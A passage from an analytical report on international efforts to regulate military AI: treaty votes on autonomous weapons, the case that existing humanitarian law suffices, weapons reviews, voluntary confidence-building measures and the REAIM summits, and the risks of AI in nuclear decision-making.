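The phrase "without human intervention" is more likely to cause trouble. An army could have an operator approve a target every few seconds, with no time to examine any of them, and argue that the weapon is no longer autonomous. If many armies did this, the treaty would not apply to some of the attacks that most worry its supporters. A requirement of meaningful human control would help only if it also covered what the operator knows and how long they have to decide.

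### How many governments want a treaty?

Austria has taken a resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee every year since 2023. Brazil and Mexico were among the co-sponsors in 2025. Austria's senior disarmament diplomat, Alexander Kmentt, wants the General Assembly to build political momentum while the CCW talks continue, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

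The UN records the votes on these resolutions. Stop Killer Robots and its research arm, Automated Decision Research, compiled the other figures in the table from governments' statements.

| Count | What the states did | When |
|---|---|---|
| 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Voted in the First Committee to request a UN report on states' views | 2023 |
| 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | Voted there for talks in New York open to every state | 2024 |
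| 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Voted there to urge the CCW's parties to finish their draft | 2025 |
| 163 for | Voted there for a fourth resolution | 2026 |
| 130 | Had at some point expressed support for a binding instrument | By August 2026 |
| 76 | Had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW draft | By September 2026 |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument at the Review Conference | November 2026 |

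The First Committee votes are the largest figures but weak evidence of support for a treaty, the weakest available, because a government could vote for all three texts and still oppose one. In 2023, as the United Nations reported, the committee asked for little more than a study. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The 2025 text called for work on the draft "with a view to future negotiation", but Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) complained that it did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiating urgently.

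The vote totals have not risen much either. Small changes mean little, since the same 2025 resolution received 156 votes in committee and 164 in the full Assembly a few weeks later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

The states that withheld support matter more than those that gave it. Russia and Belarus voted against in both 2023 and 2024, while China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye abstained. India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024. When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. Human Rights Watch noted that many of the opponents and abstainers had invested heavily in military AI.

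The figure of 130, which includes states outside the CCW, is a better measure of support for a treaty, though it doesn't show what each government wants the treaty to contain. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count taken halfway through the Review Conference, when governments knew a decision was close. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, told Edwards that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

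Readiness to negotiate on a particular draft is a firmer commitment, and the number of states declaring it has grown quickly. In September 2025 there were 42, of which 39 were parties to the CCW, according to the ICRC (2025). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recorded the later increase, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September session, including 70 parties. Most of these states had endorsed the draft before its last-day cuts, although Human Rights Watch still considers the final text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Far fewer supported the proposal to finish within a year, with Løvold counting about a dozen.

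The 70 supporters are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but a majority is not enough under a consensus rule. Article 8 of the convention offers another way to start negotiations. As Stop Killer Robots explains, any state or group of states can propose a protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If at least 65 agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. If all 70 supporters agreed, they would exceed that threshold by five. But some may hesitate to call a conference against the wishes of the United States and Russia, and even if it opened, the majority might not be able to adopt a protocol.

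## The case that existing law is enough

Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons say humanitarian law already governs these weapons, as it governs rifles and aircraft, and that armies need to apply it properly. The United States, Israel, Russia and India all make this argument, but for different reasons.

### How the four governments differ

The United States told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that humanitarian law already contains the prohibitions and restrictions that apply to autonomous weapons. It pointed out that for decades its navy has used the Phalanx gun and the Aegis missile defence system, which can both select their own targets. It also fears that new bans would hold back precise weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians.

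In its submission, the United States left open the possibility of new law later. It wanted the CCW's expert group to clarify how the existing rules apply and then look for gaps. The United States and six allies had already proposed draft articles stating, for example, that states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians.

American officials object to a legal standard of human control. They argue that an operator who only presses a button to approve each recommended strike may control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement. In March 2026 the US delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. In its dealings with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon similarly resisted contractual limits on fully autonomous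 weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use".

Israel took a more categorical position, telling the UN in 2024 that existing law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons in armed conflict. It distinguishes the rules of humanitarian law, such as the ban on attacking civilians, from things that may help an army follow them, such as control, predictability and reliability. No rule requires human control as such, so on this view a weapon isn't illegal merely because it lacks that control.

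In a 2025 reply that the United Nations published, Russia wrote that it sees "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. It accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how, and says direct control need not be the only option. It also rejects as premature the voluntary norms on "responsible" use that the United States prefers to a treaty. Jurist reported that at the November 2026 conference Russia cited an earlier paper in which it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

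India is more open to regulation. In its 2025 reply it supported collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" military AI, provided that they address how armies use the technology and don't restrict access to it for development. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a brief from an Indian defence think tank, links humanitarian law with technological independence and defence readiness. Unlike Israel, India treats human involvement as necessary for obeying the law. According to RNA Media's *Prevent New Arms Race*, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, called human judgement and oversight "essential" to compliance in a speech in Geneva.

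### Rules for people, whatever the weapon

The legal argument is that humanitarian law regulates what people do with weapons. The United States compares an algorithm to a rocket engine. It argues that the law applies in the same way whether the engine burns solid or liquid fuel, and should also apply in the same way whatever type of machine learning a weapon uses.

This gives opponents of a treaty an answer to the objection that a machine cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage, because the law requires the commander to make that judgment. Before sending a loitering munition after a missile launcher, for example, a commander must consider how likely it is that a bus will stop nearby. If the commander can't make a reasonable estimate, they should shorten the search, move it or call it off.

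The draft articles also require a soldier who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions to act in good faith and with due diligence, which may depend on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile could therefore lawfully rely on software that would be unacceptable for an army with an hour to spare and a pilot available.

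A flexible standard like this one is unlikely to go out of date. But two conscientious commanders could apply it and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider would struggle to prove either wrong.

Not every government accepts that humanitarian law fully applies to AI. Iran wrote in 2025 that it was premature to say so and that the law might have to adapt. It prefers binding agreements.

### A munition goes through review

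Existing law can be enough only if states check whether new weapons are lawful before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties, including Russia and China, to do so. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the Protocol, though the United States conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

In its draft, the expert group described its measures on weapons reviews and testing as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) objected that many states are already legally required to conduct reviews.

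American policy shows what a review can involve. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must, with some exceptions, approve a system before formal development and again before armed forces receive it. Legal and safety reviews are separate requirements. The process might go as follows for a munition that hunts missile launchers:

1. **Intended use.** The army says it wants to destroy launchers in open country, away from towns. Lawyers check whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether soldiers can direct it at military targets, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. Senior officials examine the plan for using it and decide whether development may begin.
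2. **Testing.** Engineers check the hardware and software, then test the munition in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, for instance by setting out decoys. Suppose they show it 100 launchers and 100 lorries, and it picks out 95 of the launchers and one lorry. Humanitarian law sets no pass mark, so the reviewers have to decide whether that is good enough for the planned use.
3. **Limits on use.** The tests also show that the munition makes more mistakes in fog. The reviewers recommend using it only in clear weather, for twenty minutes at a time, over areas with little civilian traffic.
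4. **Approval.** Senior officials look at the results and the proposed limits before the munition goes into service. The army then writes the limits into its training and rules of engagement.

An attack may be unlawful even though the weapon passed its review, for example if an officer sends the munition over a crowded market.

### When the software or the battlefield changes

In this example, 95 of the 96 vehicles that the munition picked out in the test were launchers, but the test had as many launchers as lorries. If the munition searches an area with one launcher and 300 lorries, and makes errors at the same rate as in the test, it will on average pick out about three lorries for every launcher, so roughly three-quarters of its choices will be wrong.

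The error rate may also rise in combat. The enemy might cover its launchers with tarpaulins, or local farmers might drive a type of lorry that the engineers never photographed. The US directive calls for monitoring to catch changes in the environment, the data or the way soldiers use a weapon. Monitoring helps only if someone notices the change before the munition attacks the wrong vehicles.

Software updates also complicate legal review. If the enemy starts disguising its launchers as milk lorries, engineers could retrain the software within days. The new version might find more launchers but also attack more real milk lorries. A full review could take months, during which soldiers would have to keep using the old version. Article 36 requires a review of a "new weapon" but doesn't specify how large a software change makes a weapon new. In its 2025 reply, Indonesia recommends legal reviews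 at every stage, from procurement to evaluation.

Greece worries most about systems that keep learning during operations, because they might respond to new data in unintended ways. Reviewers can test how such a system behaves now but not how it will behave after a month of fighting, so Greece wants clear operational boundaries. An army can turn off learning before it deploys the weapon and review each new version. Otherwise, it would have to limit what the system can change tightly enough for the original tests to remain valid.

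### How many states carry out reviews?

There is no official count of the states that review new weapons, because Article 36 does not require a state to announce a review or publish the result. In a 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC noted that only a small number of states were known to have established review procedures. Others may review weapons case by case or in secret.

Governments have published more about their procedures than about their decisions. The US submission describes approvals, tests and legal reviews but doesn't include a review of Phalanx, Aegis or any other weapon. Israel recommended legal reviews of military AI in its reply in the 2025 United Nations report but didn't describe one. India said it was developing a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, and Russia mentioned a 2022 concept paper on developing and using AI weapons.

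Secrecy is understandable, since a published review could reveal to an enemy that a munition fails in fog. But it weakens the argument, because defenders of existing law rely on reviews to keep unlawful weapons out of service, and outsiders mostly cannot check that this happens.

### Who answers for the ambulance?

If the munition destroys an ambulance by mistake, a court may find that neither the commander nor the developers had the intent that a war crime generally requires. The operator may only have launched the munition where ordered. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but software can't commit a crime, so that rule doesn't cover the munition's mistake.

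The United States bases its reply on state responsibility. If a state's attack breaks international law, the state owes reparation, even if no programmer has been found guilty. The United States adds that autonomous weapons could improve accountability, because system logs can record what a weapon did.

Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon its task and orders its use, and says developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their decisions. Serbia, by contrast, complained in 2025 of a "lack of explicit rules" on responsibility for what AI does. It also warned that algorithms can give the people involved the false impression that they are less responsible.

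State responsibility fills only part of the gap. It doesn't punish anyone, and victims usually depend on their own government to press a claim, which often no court has jurisdiction to hear. It also requires a breach of the law. If the army tested the munition properly and took every feasible precaution, the attack may have been a lawful accident.

Opponents of a treaty can fairly reply that the same is true when a pilot makes an honest mistake. But unlike a pilot's mistake, a fault in the munition may be repeated in every copy. This is a good reason to expect more of the people who test and approve autonomous weapons, and existing law does little to define their individual duties.

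### Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Recent wars offer some evidence on whether the law is missing or armies are failing to apply it, though many details are disputed.

The most serious allegations concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. The Lieber Institute analysis repeats reports that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each target, that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, and that the army accepted up to twenty civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking fighter. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

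If the reports are accurate, the scale matters as much as the error rate. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve a list of 30,000 people in about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and some 3,000 of those people would be on it by mistake.

Much of this would breach existing law. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and twenty seconds of checking is hard to reconcile with that duty when one identification in ten is wrong. A standing allowance of twenty civilian deaths is also hard to reconcile with the duty to weigh each attack. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for checking or a maximum error rate, so an army could dispute at what point it had broken the law.

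A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to Lavender, since officers approved the strikes. The allegations are therefore stronger evidence for rules on decision-support systems than for the treaty proposed in the CCW. They also count against the American standard of "appropriate" judgement. The Lieber Institute's analysis notes that Israeli systems and rules are very different from US doctrine, but warns that any flexible standard can become a formality when operators face too many targets. It recommends minimum procedures for checking targets and stricter control requirements for high-risk functions.

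In the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help find targets. Stop Killer Robots (2026) refers to a Bloomberg report from that March about the military's reliance on AI to speed up operations. Neither account shows that AI caused a particular unlawful strike. To judge whether it did, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what else the officers knew and how long they had to check.

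Armies have also used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, according to ThePrint. On some drones, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the final approach if jamming cuts the radio link. Existing law fits this case fairly well because a person chose what to attack, but it fits less well if the software loses that target and locks on to another.

### Better compliance or more precise rules?

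In the 2026 United Nations report, the Advisory Board members who saw compliance as the main problem were discussing international law in general, not AI. The Gaza allegations still fit their view, because an army that ignored its duty to verify targets might ignore a new treaty too. But an army can also fail to comply because it has persuaded itself that a vague duty allows what it is doing, which would be harder if the law set a minimum time for checking each target. Opponents of new law are right that humanitarian law covers these weapons, but they haven't shown that its general duties give enough guidance to an officer with hundreds of targets to approve.

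China takes an intermediate position. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed it in 2024 among the states that opposed a treaty or were undecided, along with the United States, Russia, India and Israel. Yet China has publicly supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In its 2025 reply to the United Nations, China called for human control of weapons, a system of testing, and "tiered and categorized management", and for each country to improve its own laws. The reply didn't mention a treaty, but the UN had asked mainly about military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

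China's idea of a ban helps to explain this. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, any weapon that can be switched off would remain legal. China could then join the treaty and keep nearly every autonomous weapon an army would want to use.

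## The case for starting with voluntary measures

Some governments and researchers think armies can make military AI safer without first settling whether the law needs to change. They argue that the major powers trust each other too little to negotiate a treaty now, but could still agree on modest steps that make accidents rarer and less likely to be mistaken for attacks. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) presents confidence-building measures as a way out of the deadlock over military AI.

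Rivals can adopt some of these measures with very little trust. In its 2026 work on nuclear risks, the United Nations Advisory Board distinguished trust, which often takes sustained political effort to build, from confidence, which can be built even when trust is low. For example, a navy that distrusts its rival can still be fairly confident that a missile launch is a test if the rival announced it a week earlier and the missile lands where it was supposed to.

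States can also start voluntary measures before they agree on definitions. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) describes a closed workshop that UNIDIR held in May 2024 with diplomats from all the UN's regional groups. One point raised there was that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

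The best-known voluntary effort is the series of REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and more than 50 countries endorsed its "Call to Action". The United States and China were among them, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024 with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom (Vestner and Cleobury, 2024, *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*). More than 60 countries endorsed its 20-action "Blueprint for Action". China did not, mainly because the text called for people to stay involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

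The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, several months late. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its "Pathways to Action" on the day. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, at least a quarter fewer than in Seoul. Three of them, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, have nuclear weapons. The United States and China chose not to endorse the document, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

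RSIS attributes the lower support partly to worsening relations between the United States and China and between the United States and Europe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* adds that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington or Beijing find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul.

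The Spanish text (REAIM, 2026) is more practical than its predecessors. It invites governments to test systems for their specific intended uses, train operators before deployment, keep audit trails, and appoint a senior official for responsible AI. States would also share their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, explore visits to each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

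Many of these commitments include qualifiers such as "where feasible" and "consistent with national security", so a government could endorse the text and change very little. The text mentions incident reporting only as part of each country's own record-keeping, and its list of measures between states does not include telling a rival about an accident.

### The American declaration and the Global Commission

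On the last day of the Hague summit, the United States issued its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to Perry World House (2026), the United States wanted to describe irresponsible behaviour in much more detail than the summit's text did. A revised version followed in November 2023. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) names the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic among the countries that joined.

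The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* requires military AI to comply with international law and to operate within a responsible human chain of command. The revised version contains ten measures. According to Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, systems should have explicit, well-defined uses, be rigorously tested throughout their lives and be able to detect and avoid unintended behaviour. Auditors should be able to examine them, and senior officials should review high-consequence applications.

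The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the United States had suspended its efforts. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle. Other countries can still apply the ten measures, but nobody now brings them together to compare results.

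The Hague summit also led to an independent Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which worked under a two-year Dutch mandate. South Korea launched its report, *Responsible by Design*, at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues. RSIS lists its five core recommendations:

- base military AI on ethical principles and international law
- adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life
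- conclude a legally binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control
- create a permanent forum for dialogue
- set up a central network of experts to spread knowledge

The states at A Coruña took up only the first two. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states did not want conditions on their arsenals, and that governments were wary of paying for new institutions. The commission had recommended a treaty for the most dangerous use of AI, but the states in the voluntary process dropped it.

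### Six measures and what they reveal

In its 2026 report, the Advisory Board suggested a toolbox of measures for AI. Some would mainly prevent accidents, while others would stop a rival from misreading one. The measures also differ in how much a government has to give away.

A government could publish a declaration of policy stating which decisions it reserves for people, who approves new systems and how its lawyers review them. Rivals would then have less reason to assume the worst. The declaration would reveal little secret information because it describes rules, not equipment. But it would also prove little, since a government can publish one policy and follow another. The Board concluded that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold states to account.

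**Incident notification.** After an accident, a government would tell others what kind of system was involved, where and when it happened, and whether anyone had ordered the action. This could prevent retaliation for something nobody intended. It is the most revealing of the six measures, because a rival could learn which system is unreliable and perhaps how to make it fail again. In 2013 a UN expert group recommended similar notices for spacecraft emergencies and dangerous re-entries, but a drone that fails over its own country's territory is easier to hide than a falling satellite, which other countries can often see.

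A hotline lets each side question the other, but it reveals only what the caller chooses to disclose, so a caller can use it to lie or play for time. It also has to work during an incident. States in the UN's cyber security talks agreed to build a directory of official contacts and to practise using it in simulated incidents. A hotline for military AI would need engineers on call as well as diplomats, since a diplomat may not know why a drone changed course.

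Exchanging definitions of key terms reduces misunderstandings and reveals almost no secrets. If an officer says on a hotline that a drone was "under human control", one navy may think somebody was steering it, while another may think a commander had approved its patrol area. In 2013 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed to share lists of their cyber terms voluntarily, with a common glossary as a longer-term aim.

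Armies could agree on common standards for testing an AI system, such as trying it in fog, against decoys and with its radio link jammed. They could share these methods but keep the results secret, because those would show an enemy where the system fails. Common standards would reduce the risk that an army fields a system it has barely tested. They would also give rivals some reassurance if the rivals believe the tests take place, but sharing the methods doesn't prove that.

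Under capacity-building, countries with more expertise would train the officials, lawyers and engineers of countries with less. This could prevent accidents in armies that buy AI they cannot evaluate. But recipients may have to show their suppliers or allies where their forces are weak, and teaching them to use military AI safely also teaches them, to some extent, to use it.

### What states said they would accept

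At the 2024 workshop, UNIDIR asked the diplomats to score a list of possible measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. Puscas gives these averages, among others:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military-to-military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
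| Fund training for legal reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The diplomats gave the highest acceptability score to national strategies, which a government can write alone. They expected the most impact from agreed principles for high-risk uses, such as a joint declaration not to use AI in certain ways, but found these less acceptable. Puscas suggests this is because they involve a political commitment. Military talks did well on both scores, probably because they require only discussion.

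UNIDIR invited a limited group of states and describes the results as illustrative, so a difference of 0.1 between scores means little. UNIDIR did not ask for a separate score for incident notification or hotlines, although workshop participants discussed incident reporting and a way to signal unexpected behaviour by a system. The survey took place before the United States changed its policy in 2025.

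### A collision at sea

Suppose a navy is testing uncrewed patrol boats in disputed waters. One loses contact with its operators at two in the morning, turns and rams a rival navy's frigate, killing two sailors. Three more boats of the same type are a few kilometres away and heading towards the frigate.

If the two navies have no arrangement, the frigate's captain cannot tell whether the boat attacked, malfunctioned or was hacked, and nobody is on board to answer the radio. The other boats could arrive within minutes, so the captain sinks them. Their owner is still investigating what happened to the first boat when it learns that a rival has destroyed three others. It sends warships, and by morning each government has accused the other of starting a fight.

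During the Cold War, crewed ships of the United States and the Soviet Union had dangerous encounters. The two countries' 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted military activities in international waters and provided for notification of naval exercises, as Puscas describes. Suppose the two navies in the example have adapted that model to uncrewed vessels, agreeing to announce trials in advance and report any loss of control at once.

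The captain now knows from an announcement the week before that the boats are being tested. When the first boat stops responding, the owner's duty officer calls the rival's naval headquarters, explains that nobody is controlling it, and promises to halt the others. The captain may doubt the explanation, but sees the three boats stop on radar and holds fire. The governments still have to deal with two deaths, but they can do so over several weeks.

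The arrangement works here because the captain has a few minutes. If the frigate's guns were in automatic mode, they might fire on the other boats before the duty officer picked up the phone. A government could also ram a ship deliberately and report a malfunction. Its rival might accept that explanation the first time but probably wouldn't by the third.

The questions that the Advisory Board left open about scope, actors and outcomes all matter in this case:

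- **Scope.** If the arrangement covers only accidents, the owner may delay the call until it has ruled out a hacker. A duty to report any loss of control, whatever the cause, would avoid that delay.
- **Actors.** A private contractor might be running the trial, or the boat might belong to a coastguard. An arrangement between navies might then not apply.
- **Outcomes.** To prevent collisions, the navies would have to keep uncrewed boats at a safe distance from each other's ships. To prevent retaliation, they need a fast and reliable call.

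### The record of earlier schemes

Governments have decades of experience with voluntary reporting. The UN set up a report on military expenditure in 1981. In 1991 it added the Register of Conventional Arms, in which states declare their arms imports and exports. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, countries also exchange forms about research centres, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease.

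The Advisory Board found that reporting on military expenditure had fluctuated, while the arms register had kept its value partly because it shared reporting work with the Arms Trade Treaty. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, told the Board that some states were withdrawing from reporting on conventional arms.

The Board concluded that states tend to neglect stand-alone measures, but that measures linked to a treaty weaken if the treaty collapses. This complicates the case for starting with voluntary measures on AI, because there is no treaty yet to link them to. Such measures might last longer if states attached them to existing work, such as weapons reviews or naval agreements.

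Puscas also describes submissions of the biological weapons forms as scant and inconsistent. Some countries lack trained staff, but unwillingness has been the bigger and more persistent obstacle. A country may report no major changes when its biotechnology industry has advanced greatly, or may make an innocent mistake that looks like deception. The forms also risk falling behind the science, and forms about AI would probably become outdated faster. Neither Puscas nor the Board gives reporting rates, so their findings don't establish how large the participation problem is.

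Europe had more success, at least for a time. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to voluntarily notify one another of major military activities and allow observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added measures that states could verify, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for inspections and annual exchanges of military information. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should draw on the latest version of the Vienna Document to develop similar measures for AI. One difficulty is that a post-1990 version set its limits in numbers of troops and tanks, which have no obvious equivalent for software.

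These measures did not prevent the war in Ukraine, and the Board sees a fundamental shift in the European security order, which had long relied on them. Still, they show that governments can make voluntary steps stricter over about fifteen years if they want to.

The Board considers crisis channels and launch notifications still effective. They deal with events that a rival can often observe, and each side benefits immediately if the other doesn't panic. Annual forms describe things a rival can't easily see, and their benefit is less immediate. The record is therefore more encouraging for incident notification and hotlines than for general declarations of policy, although governments find such declarations easiest to accept.

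### Do voluntary steps replace binding ones?

Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons suspect that their opponents offer voluntary measures to avoid one. In 2022 a group of ten countries, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace binding rules, as did the Non-Aligned Movement in a separate paper. Pakistan argued in 2023 that such measures make sense only alongside law.

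Governments that resist a treaty describe voluntary measures differently. Puscas notes that Russia's 2022 paper discussed them in connection with collective security, without presenting them as a step towards a treaty. Türkiye wanted to give them priority in a step-by-step approach. The United Kingdom said that a treaty alone could not adequately reduce risks and build confidence, but that voluntary measures did not rule out a treaty and states would need them even with one.

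The Board likewise wrote that measures for emerging technologies should complement existing frameworks, not replace them. In his 2018 disarmament agenda, Guterres described voluntary measures as a possible baseline for binding ones, which is roughly how Europe's measures developed. Treaty supporters can point out that, more recently, states at A Coruña left out the Global Commission's proposal for a binding nuclear agreement, and that in November 2026 the United States offered a non-binding document on autonomous weapons while others were asking for a protocol.

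Whether a voluntary measure competes with a treaty depends on its subject. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons would cover much of the same ground as the proposed protocol, so governments could cite it as a reason not to negotiate. Puscas suspects this is why some states were reluctant to support such a code. A duty to report runaway boats would not compete in this way, because the CCW expert group's December 2025 draft did not require states to tell each other about accidents. Treaty supporters could therefore accept incident notification without giving up anything they are trying to negotiate.

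## The case for protecting nuclear decisions first

Some governments and researchers want states to begin with one narrow rule, that people and not machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and to settle the broader arguments about military AI later. They would start there because a drone that attacks the wrong lorry may kill several people, while a nuclear war that starts by mistake could kill many millions and nobody could undo it.

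The rule also looks easier to agree on than a treaty on autonomous weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and several of them have already promised that people will decide whether to use them. Negotiators could agree on the rule without defining an autonomous weapon or settling how long an officer needs to check a target.

Few governments, however, want to delay every other rule until nuclear decisions are protected. Mexico sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, and it was also one of the seven countries that proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Luna (2026) reports in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* that earlier that month Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. The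 Global Commission on military AI likewise recommended a binding nuclear agreement alongside four broader measures.

### How AI could make nuclear use more likely

Software can help start a nuclear war even if it doesn't control the launch of weapons. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, made this argument in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), which he presented to a meeting of Nobel laureates that July. He quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who had said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large volumes of data. Although the commander was describing analysis rather than launch orders, mistakes in that analysis can lead people to give a bad order.

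Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track objects in flight. Software that sorts these signals learns from examples, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train it on test launches and simulations, and it might misread a pattern that neither contained.

An adversary could also tamper with the data. According to Arms Control Today, many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making. An adversary might teach the software to ignore a certain type of missile by altering its training data, or make a live sensor report an attack that isn't happening by feeding it false readings.

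A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned in November 2026 that fast AI processing could leave leaders less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Kimball thinks the speed also threatens human oversight of the plans that support leaders' decisions. That oversight matters because a leader with a few minutes can only choose among options that a person or program has already prepared.

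Leaders and officers may accept a machine's recommendation because they have no time to check it. Fausto added that governments will have to interpret the behaviour of complex systems as well as the intentions of other countries. If a rival's bombers suddenly scatter to remote airfields, for instance, its leaders may be preparing for war, or a commander may have followed advice from an overcautious program.

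Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, so countries hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. In 2021 a US national commission on AI predicted that the technology would combine data from many sensors and make it faster to find and hit targets. If a country has three missile submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 50 per cent chance of knowing where each one is, the rival knows all three positions 12.5 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90 per cent, that figure rises to about 73 per cent.

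These numbers are invented, and an attacker that finds a submarine must still sink it. The submar

ines' owner could also use AI to plan quieter routes or design decoys. But a government that only suspects its forces are exposed may still act as if they were. It might plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or give local commanders authority to fire. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership.

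Tracking is the hardest of these mechanisms for a narrow rule to cover. Every nuclear power could keep people in charge of launch decisions and still weaken strategic stability by using AI to track its rivals' submarines.

### How AI could steady a crisis

AI might also prevent a nuclear war. Fausto acknowledged that it could process large amounts of data quickly, identify threats more accurately and give governments a better picture of events. The Advisory Board's Russian member made a similar point about early warning in 2024.

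Faster analysis of warnings could give a president more or less time to decide. Suppose software assesses a warning in one minute, while analysts need five. The president would have four more minutes to think, ask questions or call the other side if the armed forces passed on the time saved. But they might instead use it to prepare a response sooner, in which case the president may face a choice earlier than before.

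Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. If a country fears that its rival is fuelling missiles, software that searches satellite images every hour might show no activity at the launch sites. But the country could use the same software to target those sites, and the rival can't tell which use the country intends.

AI helps most when it works as an additional check. A program that compares a new signal with thousands of past reflections and test launches could help an officer dismiss a false alarm. If the program replaces the officer or the older sensors, the country loses its means of catching the program's mistakes.

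### A false alarm in numbers

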